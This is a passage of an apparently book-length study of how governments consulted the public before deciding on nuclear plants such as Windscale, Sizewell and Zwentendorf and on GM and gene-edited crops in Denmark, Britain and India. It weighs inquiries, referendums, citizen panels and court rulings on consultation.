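The radiation estimate shows how the inquiry handled risk. In an annex to the report, Pochin added up the doses that workers and the public would receive from a year's operation, multiplying the average dose by the number of people exposed. On cautious assumptions about discharges, the total was 21,900 man-rem, the unit then in use for the combined dose to a population. The international radiation protection commission estimated one fatal cancer for every 10,000 man-rem, so each year of operation might cause

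21,900 × 0.0001 ≈ 2.2 fatal cancers.

More than half of this came from krypton-85, a radioactive gas, and without it the figure fell to 0.9. Parker recommended that BNFL try to develop equipment to capture the krypton. He also wanted an independent check on security, regular measurement of radioactivity in local people's bodies, a single inspectorate for all discharges, and an advisory system on radiation limits that included an independent person with environmental interests. According to Hansard (1978), the government accepted twelve of his recommendations at once and the purpose of three others.

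### How Parliament came to decide

Planning law left the decision to Shore alone. More than 200 MPs had signed a motion asking for a debate first, but a minister deciding a planning application has to act rather like a judge and cannot argue the merits in public beforehand. To allow a debate, Shore announced in March 1978 that he would refuse BNFL's application and then lay before Parliament a special development order, a legal instrument that gave permission for the same plant. Hansard's *Windscale Inquiry Report* (1978) records one MP's remark that the minister was saying "No" so that he could later say "Yes".

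The Commons held a full day's debate on March 22. Opponents forced a vote on a procedural motion and lost by 186 to 56. In May David Steel, the Liberal leader, moved that the order be withdrawn, and MPs had three hours to debate his motion. Steel thought the burden of proof should lie with those who wanted to go ahead, since Parliament would find it hard to reverse such a commitment. He gave the example of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. MPs had heard in 1962 that it would cost at most £170 million, and by 1978 the figure was £1,137 million. Steel also wanted Britain to wait for an international study of reprocessing that the United States had started. Shore told the House that its vote that night would decide whether the development went ahead (Hansard, *Windscale Special Development Order*, 1978). The order survived by 224 votes to 80 (*The UK Windscale inquiry*, 1979).

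The procedure made Shore more accountable in one respect, because he had to defend the plant in person before MPs who could defeat him. It also meant that 224 MPs shared the decision with him. MPs had demanded the debate, however, so this does not look like blame avoidance.

THORP opened in 1994. In 2005 its operators found that a broken pipe had been leaking dissolved fuel into a sealed chamber for months, and a court later fined the operating company £500,000. The plant stopped reprocessing in 2018. By then Britain had abandoned the fast breeder reactors that were meant to burn plutonium, and it was left with about 140 tonnes of separated plutonium, much of it from older fuel. By 2025, when the government decided to convert this stock into a form suitable for burial at the taxpayer's expense, those who had approved the plant in 1978 had long since left office.

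### Was the inquiry a fair test?

According to Hansard, Shore doubted in the March debate whether any Western country had examined a nuclear proposal more openly. A good deal supports his view. BNFL's witnesses faced months of hostile questioning, and Parker ordered the company to produce information it was unreasonably withholding. He also commissioned his own measurements where he thought the evidence was thin. The one exception was terrorist threats and counter-measures, which the parties agreed not to discuss in detail. An MP complained that the public therefore could not judge that part of the report.

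When the report came out, Friends of the Earth accused Parker of treating whatever BNFL wanted to do as feasible and whatever objectors proposed as unproven. Greenhalgh, a former director of the British Nuclear Forum, an industry body, replied in the IAEA Bulletin that Parker had not made the decision. That is correct, but Shore and the MPs who supported him relied heavily on Parker's findings.

The sociologist Brian Wynne made a different criticism in *Rationality and Ritual* (1982). He had studied the inquiry while taking part in it as an activist, as he told Antonsen and Nilsen in *Strife of Brian* (2013). Without accusing Parker of favouring BNFL, he argued that a court-like procedure treats a political disagreement as a set of factual questions with correct answers. Once the judge has answered them, the political choice appears to follow from the evidence, and anyone who still objects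 appears irrational. The hearing then serves as a ritual that gives authority to a commitment, whatever facts it also establishes.

Wynne (1983), in *Science and Law as Conflict-Resolving Institutions*, gives an example from Ravenglass, a village on an estuary near the Windscale discharge pipe. Objectors asked a government scientist whether anyone had ever made certain measurements there, and he said no. They were trying to show that the authorities knew too little to be trusted with a much larger plant. Parker took the question as an allegation that the air was dangerous, adjourned the hearing and ordered tests. The contamination turned out to be well below the official limits, the objectors were accused of scaremongering, and their argument about the authorities was lost.

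In a smaller example from Parker's own report, one party had said that God never made plutonium, and its expert witness later conceded that a natural reactor in Gabon had produced some in the distant past. Parker concluded that calling plutonium a "Faustian bargain" was "no more than emotive nonsense". The geology was right, but it has no bearing on whether a society should take on a danger that will outlast it, which is what people who speak of a Faustian bargain are usually asking.

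Parker also believed that much public anxiety came from a lack of reliable information. Scholars now call the assumption that people oppose a technology because they know too little about it the deficit model. Wynne became one of its best-known critics in later disputes, including the one over GM crops. Parker did say that even groundless fears were real and that he had to take them into account. But he gave no weight to the opinion polls and petitions he received, partly because he thought their questions worthless.

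Wynne's account is a little hard on Parker. The people of Ravenglass had an interest in knowing what they were breathing, and a high reading would have badly damaged BNFL. Wynne also says that Parker mistook criticism of how the regulatory system was organised for attacks on the honesty of the people in it. Parker did sharply reject attacks on their honesty, but he also proposed changing the system's organisation, with a single inspectorate and an independent voice on radiation limits.

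The criticism is much stronger when applied to the final weighing. Pochin could estimate 2.2 deaths for each year of operation, but no measurement could show whether those deaths were acceptable in return for fuel and foreign earnings. Cross-examination could not establish what other governments would do about nuclear weapons over the next thirty years. Parker called the risks "very small" and said the advantages of foreign business "clearly outweighed" the disadvantages. Those were political judgements, and he presented them in the same list of conclusions as his findings about fuel and waste.

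### A longer hearing at Sizewell

Britain's next major nuclear inquiry considered Sizewell B in Suffolk, which would be the country's first pressurised water reactor, a type already common abroad. The inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, sat for 340 days between January 1983 and March 1985. He had his own barrister to test evidence that no objector could afford to challenge, and the Central Electricity Generating Board had to defend its forecasts of cost and demand in great detail. The government again refused to fund objectors, who had to keep up with a hearing more than three times as long as the one at Windscale.

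Layfield recommended approval, and the energy secretary gave consent in March 1987, less than a year after the Chernobyl accident. The extra 240 days changed the reasoning more than the result. Layfield accepted that the public's view should count in deciding how much risk was tolerable, and thought Parliament could best represent it. He asked the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, to publish its guidelines on tolerable risk for discussion, and it did so in 1988. This partly separated the two things that Wynne had accused Parker of conflating.

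### Austria: a vote on a finished plant

Unlike British voters on Windscale and Sizewell, Austrians had a direct say on Zwentendorf, a reactor on the Danube north-west of Vienna, but only after publicly owned utilities had finished building it. Bruno Kreisky's Social Democratic government had organised public debates from 1976, many of which ended in uproar. In 1978 the Social Democrats used their majority to pass a law allowing the plant to start, and parliament then put that law to a referendum.

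Austria voted on November 5, 1978, with a turnout of 64%. The law failed by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of about 30,000 votes. The result was binding under the constitution, so the law could not take effect. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, and some conservatives who did not oppose nuclear power probably voted no to force him out. He stayed in office and won a larger majority six months later.

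In December 1978 parliament went further than the voters had asked and banned generating electricity from nuclear fission anywhere in Austria. In 1999 it put the ban into the constitution. The utilities kept Zwentendorf in working order until 1985, hoping that opinion would change. Taxpayers and the utilities' customers bore the loss on the plant, which never produced any power, and the utilities built a coal-fired station nearby.

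Hoedl (2019), in *A social license for nuclear technologies*, counts the Austrian debate among early attempts at public engagement that proved counter-productive because they led to the cancellation of expensive projects. That is a fair description if the purpose was to open the plant. But Hoedl also says that a developer who seeks society's consent must be ready for a refusal, and by that standard the Austrian government's mistake was to hold the vote after construction, when a refusal cost much more than it would have before.

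### Sweden: three ways to say the same thing

Sweden's main parties had been divided over nuclear power for years when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. The Social Democrats, who had resisted a referendum, then agreed to one. The parties negotiated the wording among themselves and produced three options, called lines:

| | What it proposed | Share of votes |
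|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Use up to twelve reactors, including those still under construction, then phase them out as the need for electricity allowed | 18.9% |
| Line 2 | The same, with more energy saving and public ownership of large new power stations | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | Build no more, and close the six working reactors within ten years | 38.7% |

Another 3.3% of voters cast blank ballots. Turnout on March 23, 1980 was about 76%.

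All three lines promised an eventual end to nuclear power, so Swedes who wanted to keep it permanently had no option that matched their view. Lines 1 and 2 were almost identical on the reactors, but Line 2 added a clause on public ownership. This made it hard for the conservative Moderates to support Line 2 and let the Social Democrats avoid campaigning beside them. No single line won a majority, but Lines 1 and 2 together had a clear majority for finishing the twelve reactors.

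The referendum was advisory. Parliament resolved that summer to close the last reactor by 2010, a date that did not appear on any of the ballot papers. Later governments closed only two reactors under the phase-out policy, at Barsebäck in 1999 and 2005, and the state compensated the owner. Other reactors shut because their owners found them unprofitable, and six are still running. In 2010 parliament voted to allow new reactors to replace old ones on existing sites. It has since removed the limits on their number and location, and in 2025 it approved state loans and price guarantees for companies that build them.

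Politicians could defend nearly all of this as faithful to the 1980 referendum, because a phase-out that moves only as fast as the need for electricity allows can go on indefinitely. Successive parliaments dropped the promise in stages without holding another referendum, and nobody had a duty to tell voters when it had lapsed.

### The Netherlands: a national discussion and an accident

In the 1970s the Dutch government planned three new nuclear power stations. After strong opposition, it agreed to hold a Broad Societal Discussion on energy policy, rather than a vote, before deciding. An independent steering group led by a former minister, Maurits de Brauw, ran the discussion from 1981 with public money. The group first collected information and competing scenarios for the country's energy supply, then held local meetings nationwide in 1983. The discussion covered energy as a whole, so participants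 could weigh nuclear power against coal, gas and saving energy. Neither the Austrian nor the Swedish ballot had allowed this.

The steering group reported in early 1984 that most participants opposed new nuclear stations, and it advised against building any. The government was not bound by this advice, and in 1985 it decided on at least two new stations, arguing that the country needed cheaper electricity and a wider mix of fuels. Parliament agreed. The government could also point out that people who attend such meetings are not a representative sample. Many participants, however, saw the decision as confirmation that the consultation had been a way to gain time.

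The Dutch government suspended its nuclear plans within weeks of the reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, in April 1986. Three years of public discussion had not led it to do so. One of the country's two small nuclear stations closed in 1997. The other, at Borssele in the south-west, is still running under a 2006 agreement that allowed it to operate until 2033.

Dutch governments have since returned to the policy of 1985. A 2021 coalition agreement called for two new reactors, and another in 2024 raised the number to four. The government named Borssele as its preferred site for the first two. The municipality asked about a hundred residents what conditions it should set, and they drew up 39 in 2023. The national government kept the decision on whether to build at all.

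## Genetically modified crops: public debates and government decisions, 1987 to 2026

The nuclear consultations relied on judges, votes and open meetings. In 1987 Denmark tried another method for gene technology, the consensus conference. A small panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts in public and then wrote a report for parliament. Other European countries copied this method when they had to decide whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops. These are plants whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, usually to make them survive a particular weedkiller or resist insects.

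### Denmark's lay panels and their imitators

The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had created to assess new technologies, ran the conferences. In the form that became standard, it recruited around fifteen volunteers of mixed ages and occupations who had no professional stake in the topic. They spent two weekends studying the subject and choosing questions. Experts answered those questions at a public conference over three or four days, and the panel then withdrew to write a report that all its members could accept. The experts could correct factual mistakes in the report but could not change its conclusions. A Danish panel therefore had some control over both the questions and the evidence, whereas the city manager had set the Cambridge review board's main question.

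The board timed the first conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, to coincide with a parliamentary debate. Levidow (2007), in *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries*, reports that parliament accepted one of the panel's main recommendations and excluded animals from the national gene technology research programme for 1987 to 1990. The board and an adult education association supported more than 500 local meetings over the next three years. Danish regulators also had to explain to parliament's environment committee how GM crops would affect farming and weedkiller use, and campaign groups often supplied the committee's questions. It is hard to say how much of this the panel caused, because a "green" majority in parliament had restricted the release of GM organisms a year earlier.

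Other countries copied the panel but not its link to parliament. In 1994 London's Science Museum organised a British conference on plant biotechnology, when Parliament had no decision to make on the subject. The organisers told the panel to write a single report with no minority opinions. The organisers then described the report as qualified support for the technology, while a campaign group published extracts to show how far the panel disagreed with the government, and no minister had to say which interpretation was right.

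The panel at a 1998 conference in France wanted a citizens' commission to be part of the government's scientific advisory committee, and some panel members wanted a moratorium on GM crops until the country had better safeguards. The parliamentary office that ran the conference passed on its own version of the advice, which kept the citizens' commission separate from the scientists.

In an earlier German exercise, about fifty people from companies, campaign groups and regulatory agencies reviewed the evidence on crops that tolerate weedkillers. The campaigners wanted to compare these crops with other ways of controlling weeds, but the organisers limited the review to the crops' own effects. The campaigners left before the end, and one said he had not imagined that "you could destroy participation by throwing paper on top of people".

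Levidow concludes that these exercises sometimes made governments answer for how they regulated GM crops, but never for their decision to promote them. He is a critic of that policy and relied mostly on other scholars' accounts, but the German dispute over framing supports his conclusion. The Danish model also lost favour in Denmark. Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon (2014), in *Why should we promote public engagement with science?*, quote the Danish scholar Maja Horst's remark that the Board of Technology was "more celebrated internationally than it is at home". In 2012 the Board lost its status as a public body and became an independent foundation.

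### Mad cow disease and British trust

For years British ministers had assured people that beef was safe to eat despite an epidemic of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in the country's cattle. In March 1996 the government announced that a new and fatal human brain disease had probably come from BSE. The human disease has since killed 178 people in Britain. At about the same time, unlabelled shipments of American soya that mixed GM and ordinary beans began arriving in Europe. In 1998 and 1999 scientists argued publicly over experiments in which rats had eaten GM potatoes.

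In 2000 a House of Lords committee diagnosed a "crisis of trust" and recommended direct dialogue with the public. Brian Wynne, who had criticised the Windscale inquiry, argues that people had distrusted official experts over nuclear power and pesticides long before BSE. He calls the common account, in which BSE was the moment the British stopped trusting scientists, a "creation myth". BSE did give officials a strong reason to admit there was a problem.

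The government had meanwhile started large field trials of crops engineered to tolerate weedkillers. English Nature, its conservation adviser, feared that farmers growing these crops would clear their fields of the weeds that insects and birds depend on. Protesters destroyed some of the trial plots. In 2000 ministers set up the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, whose members came from all sides of the dispute. The commission recommended a national debate before any decision to allow commercial planting, and in 2002 the government agreed.

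### How "GM Nation?" worked

Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, divided the work into three parts. Scientists under the government's chief scientific adviser would review the research, the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit would study the economic costs and benefits, and the public would hold a debate called "GM Nation?". A steering board independent of ministers ran the debate. Its chairman, Malcolm Grant, also chaired the commission, and its members included supporters and opponents of GM crops. Grant recalled in the Open University's *GM* that they wanted to avoid the usual consultation, which he called "a sort of instruction and half-listen exercise".

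Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues evaluated the debate without payment, because the board could not afford to hire anyone, and give the most detailed account of it in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005). They explain that the public was supposed to frame the issues, so in November 2002 the organisers held nine workshops to find out how participants thought about GM crops. Eight of the workshops were with people who had not been involved in the dispute. The organisers used the results to design the questions and materials.

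The main debate ran from June 3 to July 18, 2003. It began with six large regional meetings, which drew about 1,000 people. Local authorities and other big organisations hosted about 40 more, and voluntary groups held an estimated 600 smaller ones. These meetings were open to anyone, and some 20,000 people attended. The organisers also distributed a questionnaire on paper and online and received 36,553 replies.

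The organisers knew that open meetings would attract people with strong opinions, so they also recruited 77 people from a broad range of backgrounds, excluding anyone already active in the controversy. These people met in ten closed groups, spent two weeks reading about GM crops, talking to others and keeping diaries, and then met again. The organisers called these groups "narrow-but-deep" and regarded them as a check on the open meetings.

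The debate was short of money and time. Hagan's *Public debate or PR stunt?* reports that the commission's own advisers called the original budget of £250,000 "derisory" and warned that people might see the exercise as public relations. Ministers later doubled the budget to £500,000 and, at the board's request, gave the debate three more months. Even so, the Strategy Unit published its economic study only a week before the debate closed, and the science review came out three days after it ended. The results of the first field trials did not appear until October. Participants therefore debated without the main evidence the government had commissioned on whether Britain should grow these crops.

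The debate's purpose was also unclear. Rowe and colleagues report that they received the final list of the board's objectives only after the first workshop. One of the board's tests of success was whether its report "could reasonably be said to have had an impact on Government", but nobody had said what kind of impact would count. According to UK Parliament, the House of Commons environment committee thought the debate worthwhile but "an opportunity missed", and blamed some of the debate's weaknesses on the government's limits on time and money.

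### Whose opinions did it measure?

The steering board reported in September 2003 that people were generally uneasy about GM crops and that few wanted commercial planting soon. It also found widespread mistrust of the government and multinational companies. Attitudes had hardened as people became more involved in the subject. Those who filled in the questionnaire were especially hostile. Manson recalls in *We need to keep the GM debate alive and urgent* that only 2% said they would be happy with GM food in any circumstances, and that 93% thought profit was driving the technology.

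Both sides exaggerated what these figures meant. The biotechnology companies' trade group said that campaigners had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms, which Grant denied (GMWatch's *Britain delivers overwhelming verdict* reproduces a news report of the exchange). John Whittingdale, the Conservative spokesman, later told the Commons that the debate had shown 90% of the public to be against commercial planting, but the respondents were self-selected, so their answers could not show what the public as a whole thought.

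The evaluators had meanwhile commissioned a separate survey. Ipsos MORI's *GM Food* describes how interviewers visited 1,363 people at home between July and September 2003, filling quotas so that the sample resembled the population of Great Britain. The three sources of opinion compare as follows:

| | People | How they came to take part | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 36,553 | Chose to reply | Just over half wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances |
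| Closed groups | 77 | Organisers recruited a mix of people not active in the dispute | Wanted a delay, and became more worried about the risks |
| Survey | 1,363 | Interviewers filled quotas to match the population | 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither |

The survey is a much better guide to what the British as a whole thought. For a simple random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 36% would be

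1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,363) ≈ 0.025,

or about two and a half percentage points either way. The calculation is only approximate for a quota sample. It cannot be done at all for the questionnaire, because nobody knows how the people who replied differed from the millions who did not, and a larger number of forms would not have helped.

Even so, among survey respondents who took a side, opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by almost three to one. Forty-two percent thought the risks outweighed the benefits, and 20% thought the opposite. Yet 56% saw possible benefits for developing countries, and a similar share said they had mixed feelings. Opposition had been 56% in February and 46% in a June survey, but it would be rash to attribute the fall to the debate, because the samples were different and most of the shift was toward being undecided.

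The questionnaire and the meetings instead showed which objections people raised when they weren't limited to a few set answers, and which people cared enough to spend an evening on the subject. A minister deciding how to regulate GM crops needs to know both. The survey recorded what people said at their front doors, many of them after little thought, and only 19% considered themselves well informed.

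The closed groups were meant to bridge this gap by showing what ordinary people would think if they learned more. Their members wanted to postpone GM crops but not abandon them, and were more willing than people at the open meetings to see benefits in areas such as medicine. By their second meeting, they believed more firmly in the medical benefits but were also more anxious about the risks. The steering board argued that the general public was therefore not "a completely different audience" from the activists. In a letter to *Nature*, Campbell and Townsend objected to the use of the groups as a control, and the organisers then played down the claim that the groups were one, according to Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*. The groups' seventy-seven members were too few to measure national opinion, but their reactions are some evidence against the idea that opposition disappears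 when people learn more.

### The decision of March 2004

When the board's report came out, Beckett promised a written response and said that future announcements on GM policy would indicate what the government had learned from the debate (FarmingUK's *Margaret Becket responds to GM Nation? report*). She had imposed this duty to respond on herself, and nobody had the power to enforce it.

Beckett announced the decision in the Commons on March 9, 2004 (Hansard, 2004). Britain would oppose commercial growing of the GM beet and oilseed rape tested in the field trials, and would agree in principle to the GM maize, with conditions. The decision matched the trial results, in which fields of GM beet and rape had held less food for wildlife than conventional fields, while fields of GM maize had held more. Critics pointed out that the conventional maize had been sprayed with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller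 that the European Union (EU) was about to phase out, so almost any alternative would have looked good beside it. Beckett replied that independent scientists had since checked the comparison and found it still held.

Whittingdale asked what the point of the debate had been. He quoted leaked minutes in which a cabinet sub-committee had noted that "the public is unlikely to be receptive to this decision". Beckett answered that the commission had wanted to find out what worried people and what questions they had, and had never proposed a referendum. She said the debate had shown that most people wanted caution, strong regulation and clear labels, and that the government's rules met those wishes.

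Rowe and colleagues disagreed, judging the debate's influence minor because the government had set its policy "with no clear input from the debate results". Much of the evidence supports them. The EU had adopted new rules on labelling and tracing GM food two days before the steering board reported, so the British debate could not have produced them. The commission had also given separate advice on how to keep GM and ordinary crops apart.

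The public debate may still have had some influence. Beckett told the GM industry that it would have to pay for any scheme to compensate farmers whose ordinary crops were contaminated, and she offered guidance to farmers who wanted GM-free zones. A government that expected no public opposition would have had less reason to do either. Three weeks later Bayer, the company that owned the maize, gave it up as "economically non-viable" (Green Liberal Democrats' *Opportunity for rethink on GM crops* (2004)). No farmer has since grown a GM crop commercially in Britain. Most of the people who filled in the forms got what they wanted, though probably more because of the conditions and the poor market than because ministers had agreed with them.

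EU law would have made it hard to give the public more influence over the decision. EU countries decided on GM crops jointly, case by case, and could object on grounds of health or the environment. Distrust of multinational companies was not a lawful reason to refuse a licence, even if many people shared it. MPs had no vote on the decision either, though they had voted on the Windscale plant in 1978. When they complained in May 2004, the minister Elliot Morley told them that Britain could not simply vote for a different position where EU markets and trade were concerned. In 2005 the government closed the biotechnology commission, the body best placed to ask ministers how they had used the debate.

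### Wynne's criticism: the missing question

Officials had adopted dialogue partly because they had lost faith in the deficit model, which attributed public opposition to ignorance. Wynne (2006), in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, argues that officials had only replaced one supposed deficit with another. When ignorance of genetics no longer explained the opposition, they said that people lacked trust, failed to see that all science is uncertain, or did not appreciate the benefits. All these explanations fault the public, and none leads a ministry or a scientific academy to ask whether its own behaviour has given people good reason to doubt it.

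Wynne argues that ignorance of the science does not explain public opposition to genetically modified crops, though he does not claim that the public is well informed. In European surveys, more than 30% of people appeared to believe that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes. In interviews and group discussions where people could talk freely, they were often less worried by the risks scientists had identified than by effects nobody had predicted. They did not usually conclude that the technology should be stopped, but they wanted the authorities to admit the limits of their knowledge, to have a plan for surprises, and to discuss openly who wanted the technology and why. Officials who keep repeating a risk assessment address none of these demands and appear not to have listened.

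He sees the same problem in the government's ten-year plan for science, published in 2004. The government promised to bring the public into discussions early, but it limited those discussions to the effects of new technologies on health, safety, ethics and the environment, leaving out the purposes of the research. It also worried that public scepticism might hold back technologies that were ready for use.

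"GM Nation?" gives Wynne's argument some support. The public could raise any issue, but the government had already given the science and the economics to separate groups of specialists. The booklets for the closed groups presented opposing opinions without attribution, although people often judge a claim partly by who is making it. Levidow describes a meeting soon after the invasion of Iraq where participants compared official assurances about GM crops with those about Iraqi weapons. The chairman tried to bring them back to agriculture, but the speakers thought the comparison was relevant because they were asking whether they could believe the government. In the MORI survey, 19% felt confident that the government regulated GM food adequately, and 55% did not.

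One weakness of Wynne's argument is that it is difficult to disprove. Almost any explanation of why people object to a technology, even a true one, can be called another deficit model. Wynne also says little about what institutions should do differently. He writes that he is suggesting the basis for reform and leaves the design to others. A ministry could still act on part of his criticism, for example by letting a panel question officials about their record as well as scientists about the crop.

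### Public dialogue after 2003

The government continued to pursue public dialogue. *STS and democracy co-produced?*, by Pallett and Chilvers, describes how the government created Sciencewise, a programme to fund and support dialogue on science policy, from 2004 onwards. After some early experiments, including a card game about climate change, most Sciencewise projects settled into one pattern. A contractor recruited small groups of people to reflect the population and brought them together with experts in several regions, often with a final workshop for everyone. Ten of the thirteen dialogues running between 2005 and 2010 closely followed this pattern. Large market research companies won much of the work.

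This solved one problem of the 2003 debate, since no campaign could fill the room with its supporters. It also meant that the people with the strongest reasons to object were usually absent. The organisers looked for participants who knew little about the subject and had no settled opinion, and some critics called them "innocent citizens". A series of workshops had replaced the large national debate, and few people outside government noticed them.

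Pallett and Chilvers found that some of the workshops did affect policy decisions, including changes to the regulation of animal research in 2014 and the legalisation of mitochondrial donation, in which doctors use part of a donor's egg to prevent an inherited disease. These questions were narrower than the future of GM farming, and a government body usually had a decision to make and could use the answers. These conditions may have mattered more than the quality of the discussion. Officials may also have listened most readily when participants broadly agreed with them, and a list of successes cannot rule this out.

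Gregory (2016), in *Problem/science/society*, is more hostile. She argues that new technologies make money only when people accept them, and that workshop participants who imagine uses for a technology help make it acceptable, whether or not anyone reads the report. Stilgoe and colleagues had supported public dialogue for years, but they too admitted that its advocates might have promised too much. They also noted that most innovation takes place in private companies, while nearly all the dialogue concerned universities and public bodies.

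### India: a minister puts his name to the decision

In October 2009 India's Genetic Engineering Approval Committee recommended the commercial release of Bt brinjal (aubergine), which carried a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. The gene made the plant poisonous to a caterpillar that ruins much of the crop. The variety was developed by Mahyco, an Indian seed company in which Monsanto held 26%, and would have been the first GM food crop on Indian farms. The committee had the expertise and normally made such decisions, but it considered this one important enough to leave the final decision to the government.

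Jairam Ramesh, the environment minister, published the committee's expert report, invited written comments, and then held hearings in seven cities in January and February 2010. About 8,000 people came, including farmers for and against the crop, scientists, doctors and campaigners. Some of the hearings were rowdy. Ramesh, who would make the decision, chaired the hearings himself, so he had to listen to the arguments and reply to some of them.

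On February 9 he announced a moratorium and published his reasons in a long note under his own name, with the submissions attached. He wrote that several state governments opposed the release and that scientists disagreed about whether the safety tests, many of which the company had carried out or paid for, were adequate. He thought the new plant might affect India's many native varieties of brinjal, and he saw no urgent need for it that would justify going ahead despite these concerns. The moratorium was to last until independent studies had satisfied both scientists and the public that the crop was safe. He later replaced "Approval" with "Appraisal" in the committee's name to make clear that it gave advice.

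The people at the hearings were no more representative than those who attended "GM Nation?", and Ramesh's opponents accused him of giving in to activists. But his decision did not depend on how many people took each side. He gave reasons that others could check and dispute, and he did not say that the public had made the choice, so it was clear that he was to blame if the decision was wrong.

His test for ending the moratorium was much weaker. He did not say who would carry out the studies, how long they should take, or how anyone would know that the public was satisfied. He moved to another ministry in 2011, and his successors had no deadline. By 2026 the moratorium had lasted sixteen years. Bangladesh approved Bt brinjal in 2013, and a randomised trial there by the International Food Policy Research Institute found that farmers who grew it used much less pesticide and harvested more. The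 trial suggested that Ramesh's caution was causing Indian growers to lose crops and spray more, though it did not settle his questions about long-term health or native varieties. The growers had no obvious way to make anyone reconsider. In 2019 officials found the crop growing illegally in the state of Haryana.

Later Indian governments did not repeat the hearings, and the environment ministry approved a GM mustard for release in 2022 without them. Opponents challenged the approval in the Supreme Court. In 2024 two judges disagreed about whether it was lawful, but agreed that the government should write a national policy on GM crops after consulting the states, farmers and others.

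### England: a clear majority and a different law

After Britain voted to leave the EU, people expected the rules on GM crops to come up again. Green Alliance (2017), an environmental think tank, looked back at the 2003 debate and concluded that there was no point in holding another unless the government could say credibly what it would do with people's views.

The next consultation began in January 2021 and was about gene editing, a newer group of techniques. With these, breeders can change a plant's existing DNA at a chosen place without necessarily leaving DNA from another species in it. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2018 that edited organisms came under the same strict rules as GM ones. The British government said in the consultation paper that it wanted to exempt edited organisms that traditional breeding could also have produced, so it was honest about its position but was not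 asking an open question.

About 6,400 replies arrived in ten weeks. Among respondents, 88% of individuals and 64% of businesses wanted edited organisms to remain under the GM rules. Small majorities of academic institutions and public bodies disagreed. In September the government announced that it would go ahead. It said that a plant's safety depends on its characteristics rather than on how it was produced, and its scientific advisers agreed.

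The 88% does not show that most people in England opposed the change, because campaign groups had urged their supporters to reply. The forms in 2003 had the same limitation. Officials also had evidence from workshops and a survey on gene-edited food, which the Food Standards Agency had commissioned. Many participants accepted that gene-edited food could have separate rules from GM food. They also wanted checks that were just as thorough, and most wanted labels.

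Ministers could therefore defend the decision to change the law more easily than some of its details. The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act became law in March 2023, and the detailed rules for plants came into force in November 2025. Developers must apply to have a plant confirmed as "precision bred", and the government keeps a public register. The rules do not require labels on food in shops, although people had asked for them in the more representative research. Shoppers cannot avoid edited food if they cannot recognise it, and someone who suspected it had made them ill would find it hard to trace.

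Parliament at least debated and passed this law, so voters can hold the MPs who supported it to account, which they could not do over the maize in 2004. The Act applies to marketing in England, while Scotland and Wales have kept the older rules. The Act also covers animals, but the 2025 rules do not. England's system may change, because in May 2025 the British government agreed in principle to follow EU rules on food and plant health. The EU has been preparing to relax its own law on gene-edited plants, and in December 2025 its negotiators provisionally agreed on a version that requires labels on seed but not on food.

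## Nuclear consultations in Britain and South Korea, 2003 to 2017

Nobody could enforce Margaret Beckett's promise to respond to the debate on GM crops. But in February 2007 a High Court judge held the same government to a promise about nuclear power, and ministers had to consult the public a second time. In 2017 the president of South Korea went further than any British minister had by promising to follow the advice of a deliberative poll on two partly built reactors, even though he had campaigned on stopping them.

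### The British energy review of 2006

No company had ordered a nuclear power station in Britain since Sizewell B. In a 2003 energy white paper, a formal statement of policy, the government said that new stations were too expensive to be attractive and that the problem of radioactive waste was unsolved. It did not rule out building them later, but promised "the fullest public consultation" before changing this policy. *Power hungry*, in Solicitors Journal, recounts that Greenpeace later based its legal case on that phrase.

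Tony Blair's government began a new review of energy policy in late 2005. In January 2006 it published a consultation paper on the whole energy system and gave people 12 weeks to reply. Officials asked only one thing about nuclear power, which was whether particular considerations should apply to it, such as waste and long-term liabilities. In May, a month after the deadline, Blair told business leaders that nuclear power was "back on the agenda with a vengeance". The government announced in July that it supported new nuclear stations, and Greenpeace applied for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body has acted lawfully.

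### What makes a consultation lawful

English law contains no general duty to consult. The duty can come from a statute, an established practice or a clear promise, which gives people what lawyers call a legitimate expectation. A public body that does consult must then do it properly, even if it had no duty to begin. Since a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent, judges have applied four tests. The body must:

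- consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage
- give enough reasons for them to let people consider them intelligently and respond
- allow adequate time
- take the replies conscientiously into account when it decides

The last test is weaker than a duty to respond. Officials must consider the replies, but they need not follow them or explain to each group why they did not.

Judges also allow ministers considerable freedom in how they consult. In *Greenpeace Ltd, Regina (on the Application of) v Secretary of State* (2007), Mr Justice Sullivan said that a court would in practice find a consultation unfair only if something had gone "clearly and radically wrong", and he decided that in this case it had. According to The Independent's *PM's nuclear power consultation was a sham, court rules*, he thought the 2006 document looked like an "issues paper" because it contained no proposals,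 and that even if it had contained some, people had too little information to respond intelligently.

The most important information came out after the deadline. World Nuclear News' *Consultation ruled 'seriously flawed'* identifies the two gaps as the cost of new stations and the plan for managing their waste, the same issues that had made the government cautious in 2003. Alistair Darling, the minister responsible, argued that the review was only one stage of a longer consultation. This argument might have succeeded if the government had not announced its change of policy at the end of that stage. Sullivan also said that consultation on environmental policy was no longer "a privilege to be granted or withheld at will".

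### A second consultation and the same decision

The High Court declared that the government had breached Greenpeace's legitimate expectation, according to Monckton Chambers' *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid* (2007), but The Independent reported at the time that the judge had quashed the decision. Either way, Darling conceded that he would have to consult again.

Ministers conceded nothing about nuclear power itself. Chemistry World reported that Darling's department said the judgment was "about the process of consultation, not the principle of nuclear power", and Blair said on the day of the ruling that it would not affect the policy at all. Blair's remark is hard to reconcile with the test that proposals should still be at a formative stage. However, it is very hard to prove in court that a minister's mind is closed, and a government may lawfully consult on a policy it already prefers.

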